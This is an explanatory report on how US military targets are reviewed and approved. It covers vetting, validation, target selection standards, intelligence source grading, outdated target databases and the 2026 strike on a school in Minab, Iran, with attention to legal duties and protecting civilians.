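# Review standards for time-critical military target approval, including AI-generated target recommendations

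## How a target is approved, and what the law requires

Targeting is the process by which an armed force chooses what to attack, checks the choice and picks the means. Most of it is staff work. Analysts write up a possible target, other people check the write-up, lawyers advise, and a commander approves or refuses. The power to approve a strike, and the rank or post that holds it, is called engagement authority. Many errors occur long before anyone releases a weapon. Analysts may have misidentified a building, or it may have changed hands since they identified it.

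The 2018 edition of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* is the fullest public account of the American process. It covers operations in which several services fight under one joint force commander, and it divides targeting into a cycle of six phases: the commander's objectives and guidance, target development, capabilities analysis, the commander's decision, mission planning and execution, and combat assessment. The phases overlap in practice. As the publication uses the term, a target may be a facility, a person, a piece of equipment, an organization or something "virtual", such as a network.

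### One target through the cycle

In a notional case, an analyst believes that an enemy army repairs its field radios in a warehouse on the edge of a town. A clinic stands across the road.

Before anyone looks at the warehouse, the joint force commander has issued guidance on which kinds of target matter, how units must identify them and who may approve what. Commands also set target selection standards, which limit how old or imprecise a report can be for staff to treat it as a target. The analyst's proposal is called a nomination. Nominations can come from the commander's own staff, a national agency or one of the components, which are the subordinate commands for land, sea and air. Staff open an electronic folder and collect what the force knows about the warehouse. At this stage they are deciding only whether it deserves more work. Once the folder meets the command's quality standards,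 the warehouse goes on a list of candidate targets.

Vetting checks whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. For example, it might check whether a warehouse is a military repair shop or a civilian electronics firm with one army contract. The Joint Staff's intelligence directorate leads vetting at the national level and brings in bodies such as the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Security Agency and the CIA. Vetting is optional under the 2018 doctrine. The joint force commander requests it when a target carries a high risk of mischaracterization or may serve civilians as well as soldiers. The Joint Chiefs of Staff advise against vetting every target because that would overwhelm the agencies and pull analysts away from the hard cases. The agencies' findings are not binding, so a commander may strike a target that they doubted but bears the risk of doing so.

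The capacity argument is reasonable, but it relies on someone first judging that a target is low-risk, and some of the targets that most need a second look are ones nobody at the command has thought to doubt. Elsewhere, the same publication is worded as if every candidate has been vetted, which will not help anyone trying to establish afterwards whether a step was missing. An investigator can conclude little from the lack of vetting alone. It is more useful to find out who decided that this target didn't need vetting, and why.

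In validation, which is separate from vetting, a board at the joint headquarters or a similar body assesses whether striking the warehouse would serve the commander's aims and comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement, the orders that limit when and how a force may fight. A validated target goes on the joint target list, or on a restricted list if conditions attach to it, such as a ban on a certain munition. People easily confuse vetting with validation. This is dangerous because the board assesses the warehouse as the folder describes it, so the warehouse can easily pass validation even if the folder is wrong.

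Staff also compare the target and its surroundings with the no-strike list, which names places and objects the force may not attack, such as hospitals, schools, religious and cultural sites, and the embassies of countries outside the war. The clinic ought to be on it. If a strike would affect a listed object, the responsible commander must have the likely damage analyzed and request the object's removal from the list before anyone can lawfully authorize a strike on it. A clinic that opened last month may not be on the list yet, so staff cannot infer from its absence that it is a military site.

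The next step is the collateral damage estimate, in which trained and certified staff use a standard method to estimate the civilian harm that a strike would cause with each weapon under consideration. The Joint Chiefs state explicitly that the estimate informs the commander's decision but does not determine it. If the estimate exceeds a threshold set for the theater, the decision goes up to the Secretary of Defense or the President. Staff assume that the target has been identified correctly when they make the estimate. If the target folder describes people in a warehouse as army technicians when they are civilian workers, the estimate may be badly wrong even if the arithmetic is flawless.

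Legal advice is part of the whole approval process. The staff judge advocate, the command's military lawyer, must be immediately available and should advise at every level on whether a proposed strike is lawful and how the rules of engagement apply. The commander, not the lawyer, decides whether to approve the strike.

The joint force commander usually decides on a list of targets. The components nominate targets for a draft list, ranked by priority, which the commander approves, rejects or changes. The list may contain more targets than the force can strike in the period, so an approved target may not be struck, and some time can pass between validation and attack. The Joint Chiefs say that when considerable time has passed since validation, the intelligence agencies should have a chance to raise their concerns again.

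The unit that carries out the strike then plans it in detail, and staff check again that the warehouse still matters and that its location is right. Positive identification happens at this stage. It means reasonable certainty that the thing observed is the lawful target it is believed to be. The Joint Chiefs define it by its methods, such as visual recognition and electronic sensors, but don't specify a level of certainty, so the commander's guidance must set one. A further check, called combat identification, takes place just before and during the engagement in case something changes at the site.

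The cycle ends with an assessment, in which analysts ask whether the weapon hit, whether it had the intended effect, what harm it did to civilians and their property, and whether to recommend a second strike.

### Deliberate and dynamic, time-sensitive and sensitive

The warehouse was approved through deliberate targeting, the slower process, which is for targets chosen early enough to go through the full planning cycle. Dynamic targeting is the process for approving targets found or changed too late for that cycle. In US practice, it usually takes place during the current 24-hour period of operations.

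Deliberate and dynamic targeting differ in the time available, not in whether the target is a building or a vehicle. If a report arrives at noon that an enemy headquarters will use a warehouse that night and leave before dawn, approving the warehouse as a target is dynamic targeting, even though the building is fixed. Conversely, a force may expect a mobile missile launcher for weeks, plan the response in full and wait for it to appear. The Joint Chiefs call such a launcher an on-call target. The planning is deliberate, though the execution will normally be dynamic.

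The 2018 doctrine applies the same general standards of diligence and rigor to intelligence on the faster route as on the slower one, although staff may describe a dynamic target in less detail before the strike. They must still know enough to meet the operational and legal requirements. The faster sequence, which runs from finding a target to assessing the strike, also includes validation.

A time-sensitive target is a type of target that the joint force commander has approved in advance for immediate response because it is dangerous or fleeting. Only the joint force commander can make this designation. A component commander may propose a target and, if refused, may still treat it as critical to the component, but not as time-sensitive. Urgency on the day does not make a target time-sensitive either, since the Joint Chiefs require staff to anticipate these targets and plan for them beforehand.

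A sensitive target is one whose planned attack needs review by the Secretary of Defense or the President, typically because of expected civilian harm, diplomatic consequences or environmental danger. This higher review generally takes longer, but a sensitive target can also be time-sensitive and need a faster decision. The doctrine's example is a ballistic missile site where the collateral damage estimate exceeds the set limit. If a command has not worked out in advance how to handle such a target, it will have to do so in the short time available for the decision.

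### Which edition, and whose doctrine

The 2018 edition of JP 3-60 is no longer current. The Pentagon updated the publication in September 2024 and again in April 2026, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg News story published by NDTV. The April revision added a chapter on the future of targeting, which covers AI, and new material on reducing civilian harm. Neither later version is public. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine Hierarchy*, a chart from March 2025, lists JP 3-60 among the publications that require a military access card to open.

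The targeting process has kept its basic structure. The Joint Targeting School's *Joint Targeting Staff Course Syllabus* (2026), issued in August, still follows the six phases and includes lessons on vetting, validation, collateral damage estimation and dynamic targeting. It matters a good deal whether vetting is still optional, but an outsider cannot tell. Anyone investigating a strike after April 2026 should ask for the current text rather than rely on the old one.

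Doctrine is also not law, so skipping a step calls for an explanation but does not by itself make a strike unlawful. The 2018 preface directs commanders to follow doctrine unless exceptional circumstances dictate otherwise. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publications Operations Series* page, joint doctrine has counted as official advice since January 2019, with the commander's judgment paramount.

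NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) rests on a formal agreement among the member nations. American commanders in a NATO operation should follow allied doctrine that the United States has ratified. Where it has not ratified the doctrine, they weigh the allied procedure and follow it as far as US law and doctrine allow. For a reviewer, the main difference is legal. Nearly all the allies have joined Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, but the United States has not. The United States also counts objects that sustain an enemy's war effort as possible military objectives, which many other states and lawyers reject. An American headquarters could therefore validate an oil facility that funds the enemy's army as a target when an ally's headquarters would not.

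### The legal duties behind the checks

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I sets out the duties most precisely. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective and has no special protection. They must not launch an attack if they expect it to cause excessive civilian harm. They must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. The United States accepts much of this as customary law, and the 2018 doctrine includes the same duty to cancel or suspend.

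An object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction or capture would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Because circumstances change, a target file can go out of date. A school that enemy troops occupy can become a military objective, and it may stop being one when they leave. If the enemy clears its radios out of a warehouse on Tuesday, a strike on Thursday may hit a civilian building, even if the target file was accurate on Monday.

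When staff are unsure whether a person is a civilian, Article 50 of the Protocol requires them to presume so. Article 52 sets the same presumption for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses and schools. The Pentagon's 2015 Law of War Manual denied that customary law contained any such presumption, according to a commentary in *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), published by the Lieber Institute, the law-of-war center at West Point. The Pentagon revised the manual on July 31, 2023. Another Lieber Institute commentary quotes the new wording, which requires decision-makers to presume that people and objects are protected "unless the information available at the time indicates" that they are military objectives.

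The 2023 update to the Department of Defense's Law of War Manual added a section on feasible precautions to verify a target, according to the general counsel's statement in Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual*. The department stressed in its own release that commanders may still act quickly on good-faith assessments of the information they have. The 2023 wording still appears to be in force.

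Not all military lawyers welcomed the presumption of civilian status. One objected in the Lieber Institute's series that targeting almost always involves some doubt, and that lawyers must now advise commanders to apply the presumption without being able to say how much certainty overcomes it. Voss (2023), in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War Manual*, likewise found the changes significant and their implementation confusing. The objection is a good one, and commands must set a threshold in their own guidance. Still, the file must now contain some positive reason to think the warehouse is military, not just a lack of evidence that it is civilian.

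Even when a target is lawful, the attack must be proportionate, meaning that the expected harm to civilians and their property must not be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the commander anticipates. Harm and advantage are different kinds of things, and there is no formula for comparing them. The Joint Chiefs allow a commander in a major war to accept more risk to civilians when the target is, for example, an enemy's weapons of mass destruction, because destroying them brings a larger military advantage. But the value of destroying a missile launcher is not evidence that a vehicle has been correctly identified as one.

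"Feasible" is usually defined as what is practicable or practically possible in all the circumstances of the time, including humanitarian and military ones. This definition comes from the protocols to a 1980 convention on conventional weapons. With two days to spare, the staff can order fresh images of the warehouse, watch who goes in and out, and ask an outside agency for its view. With eight minutes, they can do little of that, but they can still read the date on the last report, check the no-strike list and use whatever sensor is already overhead. The duty is the same in both cases. It covers fewer checks when time is short, but some still apply because they take only seconds.

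It also matters where the deadline came from. A launcher preparing to fire imposes a real deadline, but a staff that hurries only to clear the day's queue has a weak claim that better checks were impossible. The claim is also weak if the staff could have done the work earlier. The Joint Chiefs advise doing as much of the coordination and decision-making for time-sensitive targets as possible in advance, so a check that was impossible in the last eight minutes may have been feasible the month before.

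Investigators then have to judge the decision without hindsight, and lawyers do this by the standard of a reasonable commander. The best-known version comes from the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia's 2003 trial judgment in *Prosecutor v. Galić*. There, the test for proportionality was what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position could have expected, making reasonable use of the information available. Much the same test applies to identification. It protects a commander who relied on sound reports that turned out to be false. It gives far less protection to one who approved the warehouse in eight minutes when a single search of the command's own database would have found a note that the clinic had moved into the ground floor.

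## Sorting reports by source, accuracy and age

Staff build a target folder from reports, such as a drone operator's sighting, an intercepted radio signal or an informant's tip. In deliberate targeting, they usually have time to compare the reports and ask for more. In dynamic targeting, they may have one report and a few minutes, and someone has to apply the command's target selection standards to decide whether the report is good enough to send to a commander.

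The U.S. Army field manual *Army Targeting* (FM 3-60, 2023) has only two categories for reported enemy activity. If the report is accurate and recent enough, staff call the activity a target. If not, they call it a suspected target, and someone must confirm it before any engagement.

In this sort, "target" means that a report is recent and precise enough to act on. It does not mean that a board has validated the target or that a lawyer has reviewed it. An investigator who finds a log entry that an object "met TSS" (target selection standards) can conclude that the report was good enough to use, but learns very little about the object.

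### The limits

Staff base the limits on the location precision the available weapons require, whether the activity occupies a point or an area, whether it is moving, and how old the information is. They express precision as target location error, the expected distance between a target's reported and true positions.

The acceptable location error for a target can depend on the weapon. In the U.S. Army's example, an enemy artillery battery must be located to within 150 meters for an attack by cannon artillery, but 1 kilometer is enough for attack aircraft. The manual does not explain the difference, but presumably an aircraft crew can look for the battery when it arrives, while a shell is aimed at fixed coordinates. If so, the looser limit leaves part of the identification to the crew, and a reviewer should ask whether the crew knew that.

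The manual also prints a sample matrix, with these limits:

| Reported activity | Maximum age | Maximum location error |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access point | 10 minutes | 50 m |
| Tor air defense missile system | 15 minutes | 200 m |
| Heavy multiple rocket launcher | 30 minutes | 100 m |
| Counter-battery radar | 30 minutes | 200 m |
| Drone ground control station | 1 hour | 100 m |
| Forward arming and refueling point | 1 hour | 200 m |
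| Printing facility | 2 hours | 50 m |
| Ammunition holding point | 6 hours | 200 m |

Most of the age limits look like guesses about how soon the target will move. An ammunition point takes longer to pack up than a missile launcher. Mobility can't explain every limit, since a printing facility rarely moves and still gets only two hours. The numbers are examples to illustrate the format. Units write their own, so an investigator can't use these to say that a unit broke the standard because its report on a radar was 40 minutes old. The investigator should use the matrix that the unit's commander had approved for that phase of the operation.

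The U.S. Army tells staff to enter in the accuracy column the largest target location error that any available weapon allows. A report can therefore pass the matrix because it is accurate enough for an aircraft, and then go to an artillery unit that needs a much more accurate location. Someone has to check the error again once the commander has chosen the weapon.

The fire support element, the staff section that coordinates artillery and other fires, drafts the standards with the intelligence section, and the commander approves them. At division level and above, an intelligence targeting officer applies the age and accuracy limits to incoming reports. When a sensor detects a priority target, the report goes to a field artillery intelligence officer or another designated officer, who checks whether the target is on the commander's priority list, how high it ranks, and whether the report meets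 the standards. If the identification is too uncertain, staff must direct another sensor at the target and tell the analysts that more work is needed.

The officer can only do this if the report contains the right facts. The manual's minimum is:

- the reporting agency and the type of sensor
- the time of the report and, separately, the time of the observation
- a description of the target, with its size, posture and activity
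- its location and the location error
- its dwell time

If a report doesn't give the location error, nobody can apply the accuracy limit. A grid reference with many digits doesn't solve this, because a person can read ten digits off a map and still be wrong by half a kilometer.

Commanders can depart from the standards, but the U.S. Army asks those who do to weigh the risks of waiting against the need to act at once. It doesn't say they must write down their reasons, though a command that wants people to be able to review its decisions later will have to require this.

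### Age and dwell time

Dwell time is how long a target of a given type is expected to stay in one place. Analysts estimate it from the enemy's doctrine and habits. The U.S. Army has them judge the source's reliability and accuracy, confirm that the size and status of the activity fit the standards, and then compare the age of the observation with the dwell time. If the observation is older than the dwell time, they must verify the information again before they declare a target, even if it was accurate and the source is reliable.

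The rule is strict because launchers can move. A trusted observer's measurement of a launcher's position, accurate to within five meters when it was made, may no longer show where the launcher is an hour later.

The age of information has to be counted from the observation, not the report. Suppose a patrol sees a launcher at 09:00 but cannot transmit until 09:40, and an analyst reads the message at 09:45. The message is five minutes old, but the information is 45 minutes old. Systems that sort messages by arrival time will make it look fresh, which is why the two separate times in the report matter.

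Passing the test proves less than it seems to. Dwell time covers the whole stay, and an observer often comes upon a target partway through it. Take a launcher that always stays 40 minutes, and a drone that happens to pass over at a random moment during the stay. The chance that the launcher is still there when the report reaches age *a* is

1 − *a* / 40, with *a* in minutes.

After 10 minutes, the chance that the launcher is still there is 75 percent. After 20 it is 50 percent, and after 39 the launcher has almost certainly gone, even though the report is younger than the 40-minute dwell time. If the drone watched the launcher arrive, the chance stays near 100 percent until the 40 minutes are up. The formula is only a rough guide because real stays vary in length, but it shows why it matters whether anyone saw the target arrive, and why a command might set its age limit well below the dwell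 time.

The manual's remedy is for staff to keep watching a priority target that has met all the criteria until someone attacks it. If they watch without a break, they don't need to estimate dwell time, because they can see whether the target has left. With a building, the danger is that its use has changed since someone last looked.

### Grading the source and the information

The manual tells analysts to judge how reliable a source is, but its sample matrix has no column for that judgment. Many armed forces use a letter from A to F to grade the source and a number from 1 to 6 to grade the particular piece of information. British naval intelligence devised this system in the Second World War, and NATO still uses it.

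The letter depends on the source's record. In NATO's standard of January 2003, which Dragos quotes in an online forum post, an A is a "tried and trusted source", and a B is one that has been successful in the past but leaves some element of doubt. An F means nobody can judge the source, usually because it is new. The number, which older US manuals call accuracy and NATO calls credibility, depends on how well the information fits with everything else known. A 1 requires confirmation by another source, and a 6 means there is nothing to compare the information with. F and 6 indicate a lack of knowledge, so they don't belong at the bottom of a ranking. A new informant may turn out to be excellent, but in a fast sort an F6 report has to go with the ones that need confirming.

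Source reliability and report accuracy have separate scales because an honest observer may mistake a decoy for a real target, and a habitual liar may report a convoy that a satellite also photographed. The two kinds of doubt also require different checks. If a trusted source reports something that contradicts the rest of the picture, an analyst should ask what the source actually saw. If a doubtful source reports something plausible, the analyst needs an observation from another source.

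The most detailed public test of how people read these grades is old. Samet (1975), in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, gave a series of written tasks to 37 US Army captains who were close to finishing an intelligence course. They did the main tasks twice, two weeks apart. In one task they saw a single grade and estimated the probability that a report carrying it was true. These were the average answers:

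| Source | Label | Average estimate | Information | Label | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 86% | 1 | Confirmed by other sources | 93% |
| B | Usually reliable | 73% | 2 | Probably true | 79% |
| C | Fairly reliable | 57% | 3 | Possibly true | 61% |
| D | Not usually reliable | 36% | 4 | Doubtfully true | 38% |
| E | Unreliable | 18% | 5 | Improbable | 21% |

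The averages fall in order from the highest grade to the lowest, but individual captains gave very different answers. They put "fairly reliable" anywhere from 40 to 80 percent, and "possibly true" across the same range. Each captain was fairly consistent from one session to the next, and they largely agreed on the order of the combined grades, but they disagreed on how likely a report with a given grade was to be true. An analyst who writes C3 to mean 45 percent can therefore pass the report to an officer who takes it to mean 75 percent, without either of them noticing.

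The captains also gave the number much more weight than the letter. Samet showed them 100 pairs of reports. The two reports in each pair predicted attacks on different camps, and one had the better letter while the other had the better number. The captains chose the report with the better number about three times in four. When they assigned probabilities to combined grades, a one-step drop on the information scale lowered the probability about as much as a two-step drop on the source scale. A report graded C1 averaged 87 percent, compared with 74 percent for A3. Later experiments have not consistently reproduced this imbalance, so it is less well established than the spread in the individual answers.

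Officers were instructed to grade source and information independently, but only 10 of the 37 captains treated the two scales as independent. The others expected an A to go with a 1, a B with a 2 and so on, and 24 said afterwards that they could not truly make the two judgments separately. Practice in the field was similar. Samet cites an earlier study of an Army exercise in which fewer than half the reports carried both grades, and 74 percent of those that did were graded B2.

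This is partly reasonable because, as Samet points out, when an analyst knows only who sent a report, the sender's record is the best available estimate of whether the report is true. But the accuracy number then adds no information to the source letter, and an officer who is reassured by both halves of a B2 is counting the source's record twice. Grades are also of little use for sorting reports when three in four reports get the same one.

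The study was small and is half a century old. Of the 37 captains, 16 had never used the scales before the course and the rest had used them for four years at most. Apart from the imagined attacks, they had only the grades to judge by. It would be rash to assume the study's percentages show what the grades mean today, but its main criticism of the scales still has support. Irwin and Mandel (2019), in *Improving information evaluation for intelligence production*, argue that such methods "mask rather than effectively guide subjectivity", and propose replacing the all-purpose scales with flexible guidelines suited to the context. Samet preferred a single numerical probability that the report is true, based on everything known, with the source's record kept separately. A number would stop two people from reading the same word differently, but it would not make the estimate right. Samet expected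 serious difficulty getting raters to give probabilities that matched how often reports proved true.

A command that has to use the grades can limit the damage with little effort by requiring one written sentence with each grade, stating what the source has got right or wrong before and what confirms or contradicts this item. A reviewer can check that sentence but can't check "B2" by itself. The scale suits software poorly because a program may have an excellent record in one region and none in another.

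### When two reports are really one

A grade of 1 requires independent confirmation. Two reports that share an origin count as one, however many agencies have passed them on.

Circular reporting is the usual reason that sorting reports by source fails. For example, an informant tells one agency that a commander is using a certain house, and the agency includes this in a summary. An allied service repeats the claim in its own report, leaving out the informant to protect the source. The first agency then receives the allied report and takes it as confirmation. The target folder now holds three documents from two countries, all based on one informant's claim.

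Staff who mistake a copied report for an independent one can become overconfident. Suppose analysts start with a 20 percent chance that the commander uses the house, or odds of 1 to 4, and that an informant of this quality is four times as likely to report this if it is true as if it is false. One report multiplies the odds by four, to 1 to 1, or 50 percent. A second, independent report of the same quality raises them to 4 to 1, or 80 percent. If the second report is a copy of the first, the probability stays at 50 percent, but staff who don't know this will put it at 80 percent. A second copy will raise their estimate to 94 percent.

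Independence also comes in degrees. Two sensors may both work properly and still produce false reports because they photographed the same decoy. An analyst who has just read that a truck carries a radar may see a radar in a blurred image where a colleague who hadn't read it would see only a truck. The manual's practice of directing a second sensor at an uncertain target adds a new observation, which is more useful if the person interpreting the image doesn't yet know what the first report claimed.

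Samet also raised the case of several sources reporting the same highly improbable thing. Under the scale's wording, such a report might get a 1 because other sources confirm it, or a 5 because it is improbable. The agreement is strong evidence if the sources are independent, but otherwise it probably means that a rumor is going around. A commander can't tell which has happened from the grade alone.

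Structured methods of analysis do not seem to solve the problem. Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin (2020) tested the analysis of competing hypotheses, in which analysts compare each item of evidence with several rival explanations, and a procedure based on Bayes's theorem, the rule behind the arithmetic above. Neither was effective at improving accuracy or handling correlated evidence. Before any formula is applied to a set of reports, someone has to work out how many separate observations the reports are based on.

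Checking whether two reports share a source mostly means tracing each one to its origin. The minimum report in the Army manual has no field for the original source, but it does include the sensor type and the time of observation. If two agencies report the same sensor type and the same minute, they are probably passing on one observation. For human sources, a reviewer usually has to ask the agency. The agency can often confirm whether both reports came from the same person without giving a name, and asking takes less time than most of the other checks.

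### Three reports on one radar

At 14:00 in a notional case, a headquarters has three reports of an enemy radar mounted on a truck. The command applies the sample limits for a counter-battery radar, so a report may be at most 30 minutes old with a location error of at most 200 meters. It has set a dwell time of 40 minutes. It has also added its own requirement that a report be graded B2 or better on both scales.

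A reconnaissance patrol saw the radar at 13:05 and measured its position to within 20 meters. The staff grade this report A2. At 13:48 a drone detected the radar parked about 4 kilometers from the position the patrol had measured. The drone's report has a location error of 80 meters, and the staff grade it B2. At 13:55 a listening post picked up the radar's signal and located it to within 600 meters. The staff grade that report C3.

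If the radar drove off as soon as each observer saw it, the area in which it might now be has been growing ever since. The radius to search is roughly the location error plus speed multiplied by age. At 18 kilometers an hour the truck covers 300 meters a minute:

| Report | Grade | Age | Location error | Search radius if it moved | Result of the sort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol | A2 | 55 min | 20 m | 20 + 16,500 = 16,520 m | Confirm first: too old |
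| Drone | B2 | 12 min | 80 m | 80 + 3,600 = 3,680 m | Ready for decision |
| Listening post | C3 | 5 min | 600 m | 600 + 1,500 = 2,100 m | Confirm first: location and grade |

The patrol is the best source and gave the most exact position, but its report now leaves the largest area to search. Within minutes, the distance the radar could have moved far exceeds the error in its reported location. Because area grows with the square of the radius, the patrol's search circle is about 60 times the size of the listening post's. If the staff want to find the radar again, the best place to start looking is the area given by the listening post's signal, even though that signal is imprecise.

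The drone's report passes every limit only if we assume the radar has not moved. By the earlier formula, if the drone found the radar at a random point in a 40-minute stay, the chance that it is still there 12 minutes later is 70 percent. Samet's captains judged a B2 report 81 percent likely to be true on average. Multiplying the two gives about 57 percent. The inputs are too rough for anyone to rely on that figure, but it shows that "ready for decision" can describe a report with close to even odds of being correct and still current. A commander who hears the phrase may well assume the odds are better.

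The three reports also have to make sense together. The patrol's position fits with the drone's, because the truck could have driven the 4 kilometers several times over in the 43 minutes before the drone's sighting. The listening post's position is harder to reconcile, because it is 900 meters from the drone's and the two location errors add up to only 680 meters. Either the radar moved at least 220 meters between 13:48 and 13:55, or there are two radars, or one of the errors was larger than expected, which sometimes happens because location error is an expected distance, not a maximum.

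So the weakest of the three reports could never support a strike alone, but it is a good reason to doubt the only one that passed. A clerk or program that sorts reports one at a time will miss this and send the drone's coordinates forward. The radar should be classed as a suspected target until someone looks again. This doubt would not have arisen if the drone had kept watching after 13:48, as the manual advises for a target that meets all the criteria.

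Checking whether the 13:55 on the listening post's message is the time of the signal or the time of sending could also change the answer. If the message was sent at 13:55 but the signal dates from 13:20, it no longer conflicts with the drone's report, since the radar had 28 minutes to cover the distance. The drone's report is then as credible as it was before the conflict appeared, but no more so, because an older signal from elsewhere doesn't show that the radar stayed where the drone saw it.

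### Civilians are not in the matrix

None of the limits in this case concerned who else was near the radar, so it would have passed whether it was in an empty field or the courtyard of an apartment block. The standards cover the target's location and the age of the report. U.S. Army staff consider civilian harm separately, when they decide how to carry out an engagement. The manual places the collateral damage estimate and the duty to take reasonable precautions at that stage. This separation is workable as long as nobody treats passing one review as passing the other.

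Under the sample matrix, staff can call a printing facility a target, in the manual's sense, if a report no more than two hours old locates it to within 50 meters. A newer report or a more accurate location would not help answer the legal question of whether that facility is a military objective or a civilian business.

Age limits suited to equipment are too long for people. An ammunition point may stay put for six hours, so a report a few hours old can still be good evidence of where it is, but it is poor evidence that the road beside it is empty, because a bus can arrive in a minute. A command that wants its fast procedure to protect civilians needs to record separately when they were last checked for, and set a much shorter age limit on that observation. The report must also state what the sensor could see, because a radar signal gives no information about bystanders, and a drone's camera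 may show an empty courtyard but not the families indoors.

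## Keeping records of fixed targets current

A report on a missile launcher loses its value when the launcher drives away, but a building's coordinates can stay correct for decades, even after the soldiers inside leave and a clinic or a school moves in. Dwell time doesn't show whether a building's use has changed, so the age of its record should be counted from the last time someone checked what people use it for.

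A small error rate per building adds up over a long list. Suppose 2 percent of the military buildings in a region change use each year. The chance that a record is still right *t* years after the last check is

0.98^*t*

Suppose, purely for illustration, that 2 percent of accurate building records become outdated each year. In a strike list of 1,000 buildings, about 20 records would be wrong if all of them were a year old, and about 180 if they were ten years old. Many of the buildings with outdated records would still be military, or empty. But a commander who reviews ten-year-old records one at a time, each with an 82 percent chance of being right, could approve the whole list without noticing how many errors it must contain.

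Staff can also make a record look more current than it is by mistake. For example, an analyst might see in a recent image that an old barracks is still standing and mark its record as reviewed. The record then has a new review date, but nobody has learned anything new about who uses the building. A record needs two dates, one for the last review and one for the newest observation of the building's use, just as a report on a launcher needs both the time of the sighting and the time of the message.

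### How the US keeps its records

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) maintains the American database of potential targets and assigns each one a "basic encyclopedia" number, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*. The main database, the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual data entry, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarizes a Los Angeles Times investigation. The changeover to its intended successor, the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS), which uses AI, is years behind schedule. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had already flagged long-standing deficiencies in 2020.

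At least two other intelligence databases have never been linked to the authoritative one, so an analyst can enter a correction in either of them that never reaches the people who build strike lists. Old data is also a familiar problem, and The Decoder notes that target data in Syria in the mid-2010s was sometimes 10 or 20 years old.

Records go out of date fastest where nobody expects to need them. The New York Times (2026) reported that before the 2026 war with Iran, the DIA had concentrated on Iran's missiles and on China and North Korea, and had given Iran's navy less attention. That was a defensible use of analysts in peacetime, but a new war plan can move a class of target from low to high priority in weeks, and analysts can't update a decade of neglected records that fast. Planners need to know how old the records are when they start writing the plan.

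One of several US safeguards against outdated records is a warning to re-verify, which tells database users that a record is out of date and should be checked again before use. Both MIDB and MARS carry such warnings, according to a July 2026 CNN report summarized in Harici's *Senior US military officers ignored system alerts on obsolete targets* (2026). The warning means that nobody has confirmed the target recently, not that the target is wrong. A senior officer had to approve a target before it could go on a strike list, but could do so despite the warning.

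*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes another safeguard, citing former military leaders: reviewers recheck that targets are legitimate in the 24 to 48 hours before a planned strike. If they notice an anomaly, they customarily refer the site for a computer comparison of old and new satellite images. This comparison is the step most likely to reveal a change of use, but it happens only if a person has already noticed something odd. A reviewer who sees only a current image of a walled building next to a base has little reason to think it odd.

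The 2018 doctrine makes vetting optional to conserve the agencies' capacity. That reason is weakest for fixed targets, because staff can vet a building months before anyone plans to strike it. It still carries some weight, since there are thousands of buildings and each vetting starts to go out of date the next day. A former senior intelligence official cited by The Decoder thought it unthinkable that a commander would skip vetting for strikes on the first day of a new campaign. If professionals consider vetting indispensable on such a day, the doctrine could require it then.

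The best-known earlier failure came in 1999, during the Kosovo war, when an American airstrike hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese citizens. Using old maps and poor methods, the CIA had mistaken the building for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site, according to The New York Times. George Tenet, then the CIA's director, told a congressional committee that database maintenance had suffered because the work force was "spread thin". The CIA had the wrong building from the start, so checking whether the arms agency had moved would not have revealed the error. Someone needed to check what currently stood at the coordinates.

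### The strike on the school in Minab

On the morning of February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, during lessons. The school was on the same block as an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) naval base, a lawful target that US forces struck in the same attack.

Accounts differ on how many missiles hit the school. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* reports that two struck the building and its grounds. *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the strike published by Just Security, counts three. It says that after the first, the principal moved pupils to a prayer room, which the second then hit. If that account is correct, it matters whether anyone looked at the site between missiles or the crew had programmed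 them all in advance.

Counts of the dead also differ. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers died (Aydogan 2026, for the Anadolu news agency), while Iranian officials told The New York Times that at least 175 people had died. Amnesty International reported 156 dead, including 120 children, according to Straight Arrow News. A Bulgarian news report, *Ударът по училище в Иран със стотици убити деца*, attributes the same two numbers to the local prosecutor, so both probably come from one count. The Los Angeles Times reported more than 150 dead, at least 123 of them children. Human Rights Watch (2026) matched some names on lists of the dead with identifying details on body bags and caskets, which is evidence for those individual deaths but doesn't establish a total.

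The Pentagon had not published its investigation by early December 2026. A preliminary review in March found the United States responsible. An officer from outside Central Command (CENTCOM), the headquarters that ran the war, then took over the inquiry and submitted findings in April, according to Cohen's July CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. In May, CENTCOM's commander said the investigation was "coming to an end", Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) reported. By October, Pentagon officials planned to hold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, and both chambers of Congress had drafted clauses to force its release. On November 22, after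 the elections, 72news.ru (2026) reported that the Pentagon had still not given the causes of the strike.

Cohen also found that commanders had not ordered the usual third stage of damage assessment, in which DIA analysts review all relevant imagery and intelligence. A US official answered that the independent investigation replaced that stage. Cohen's sources said both could have happened at the same time.

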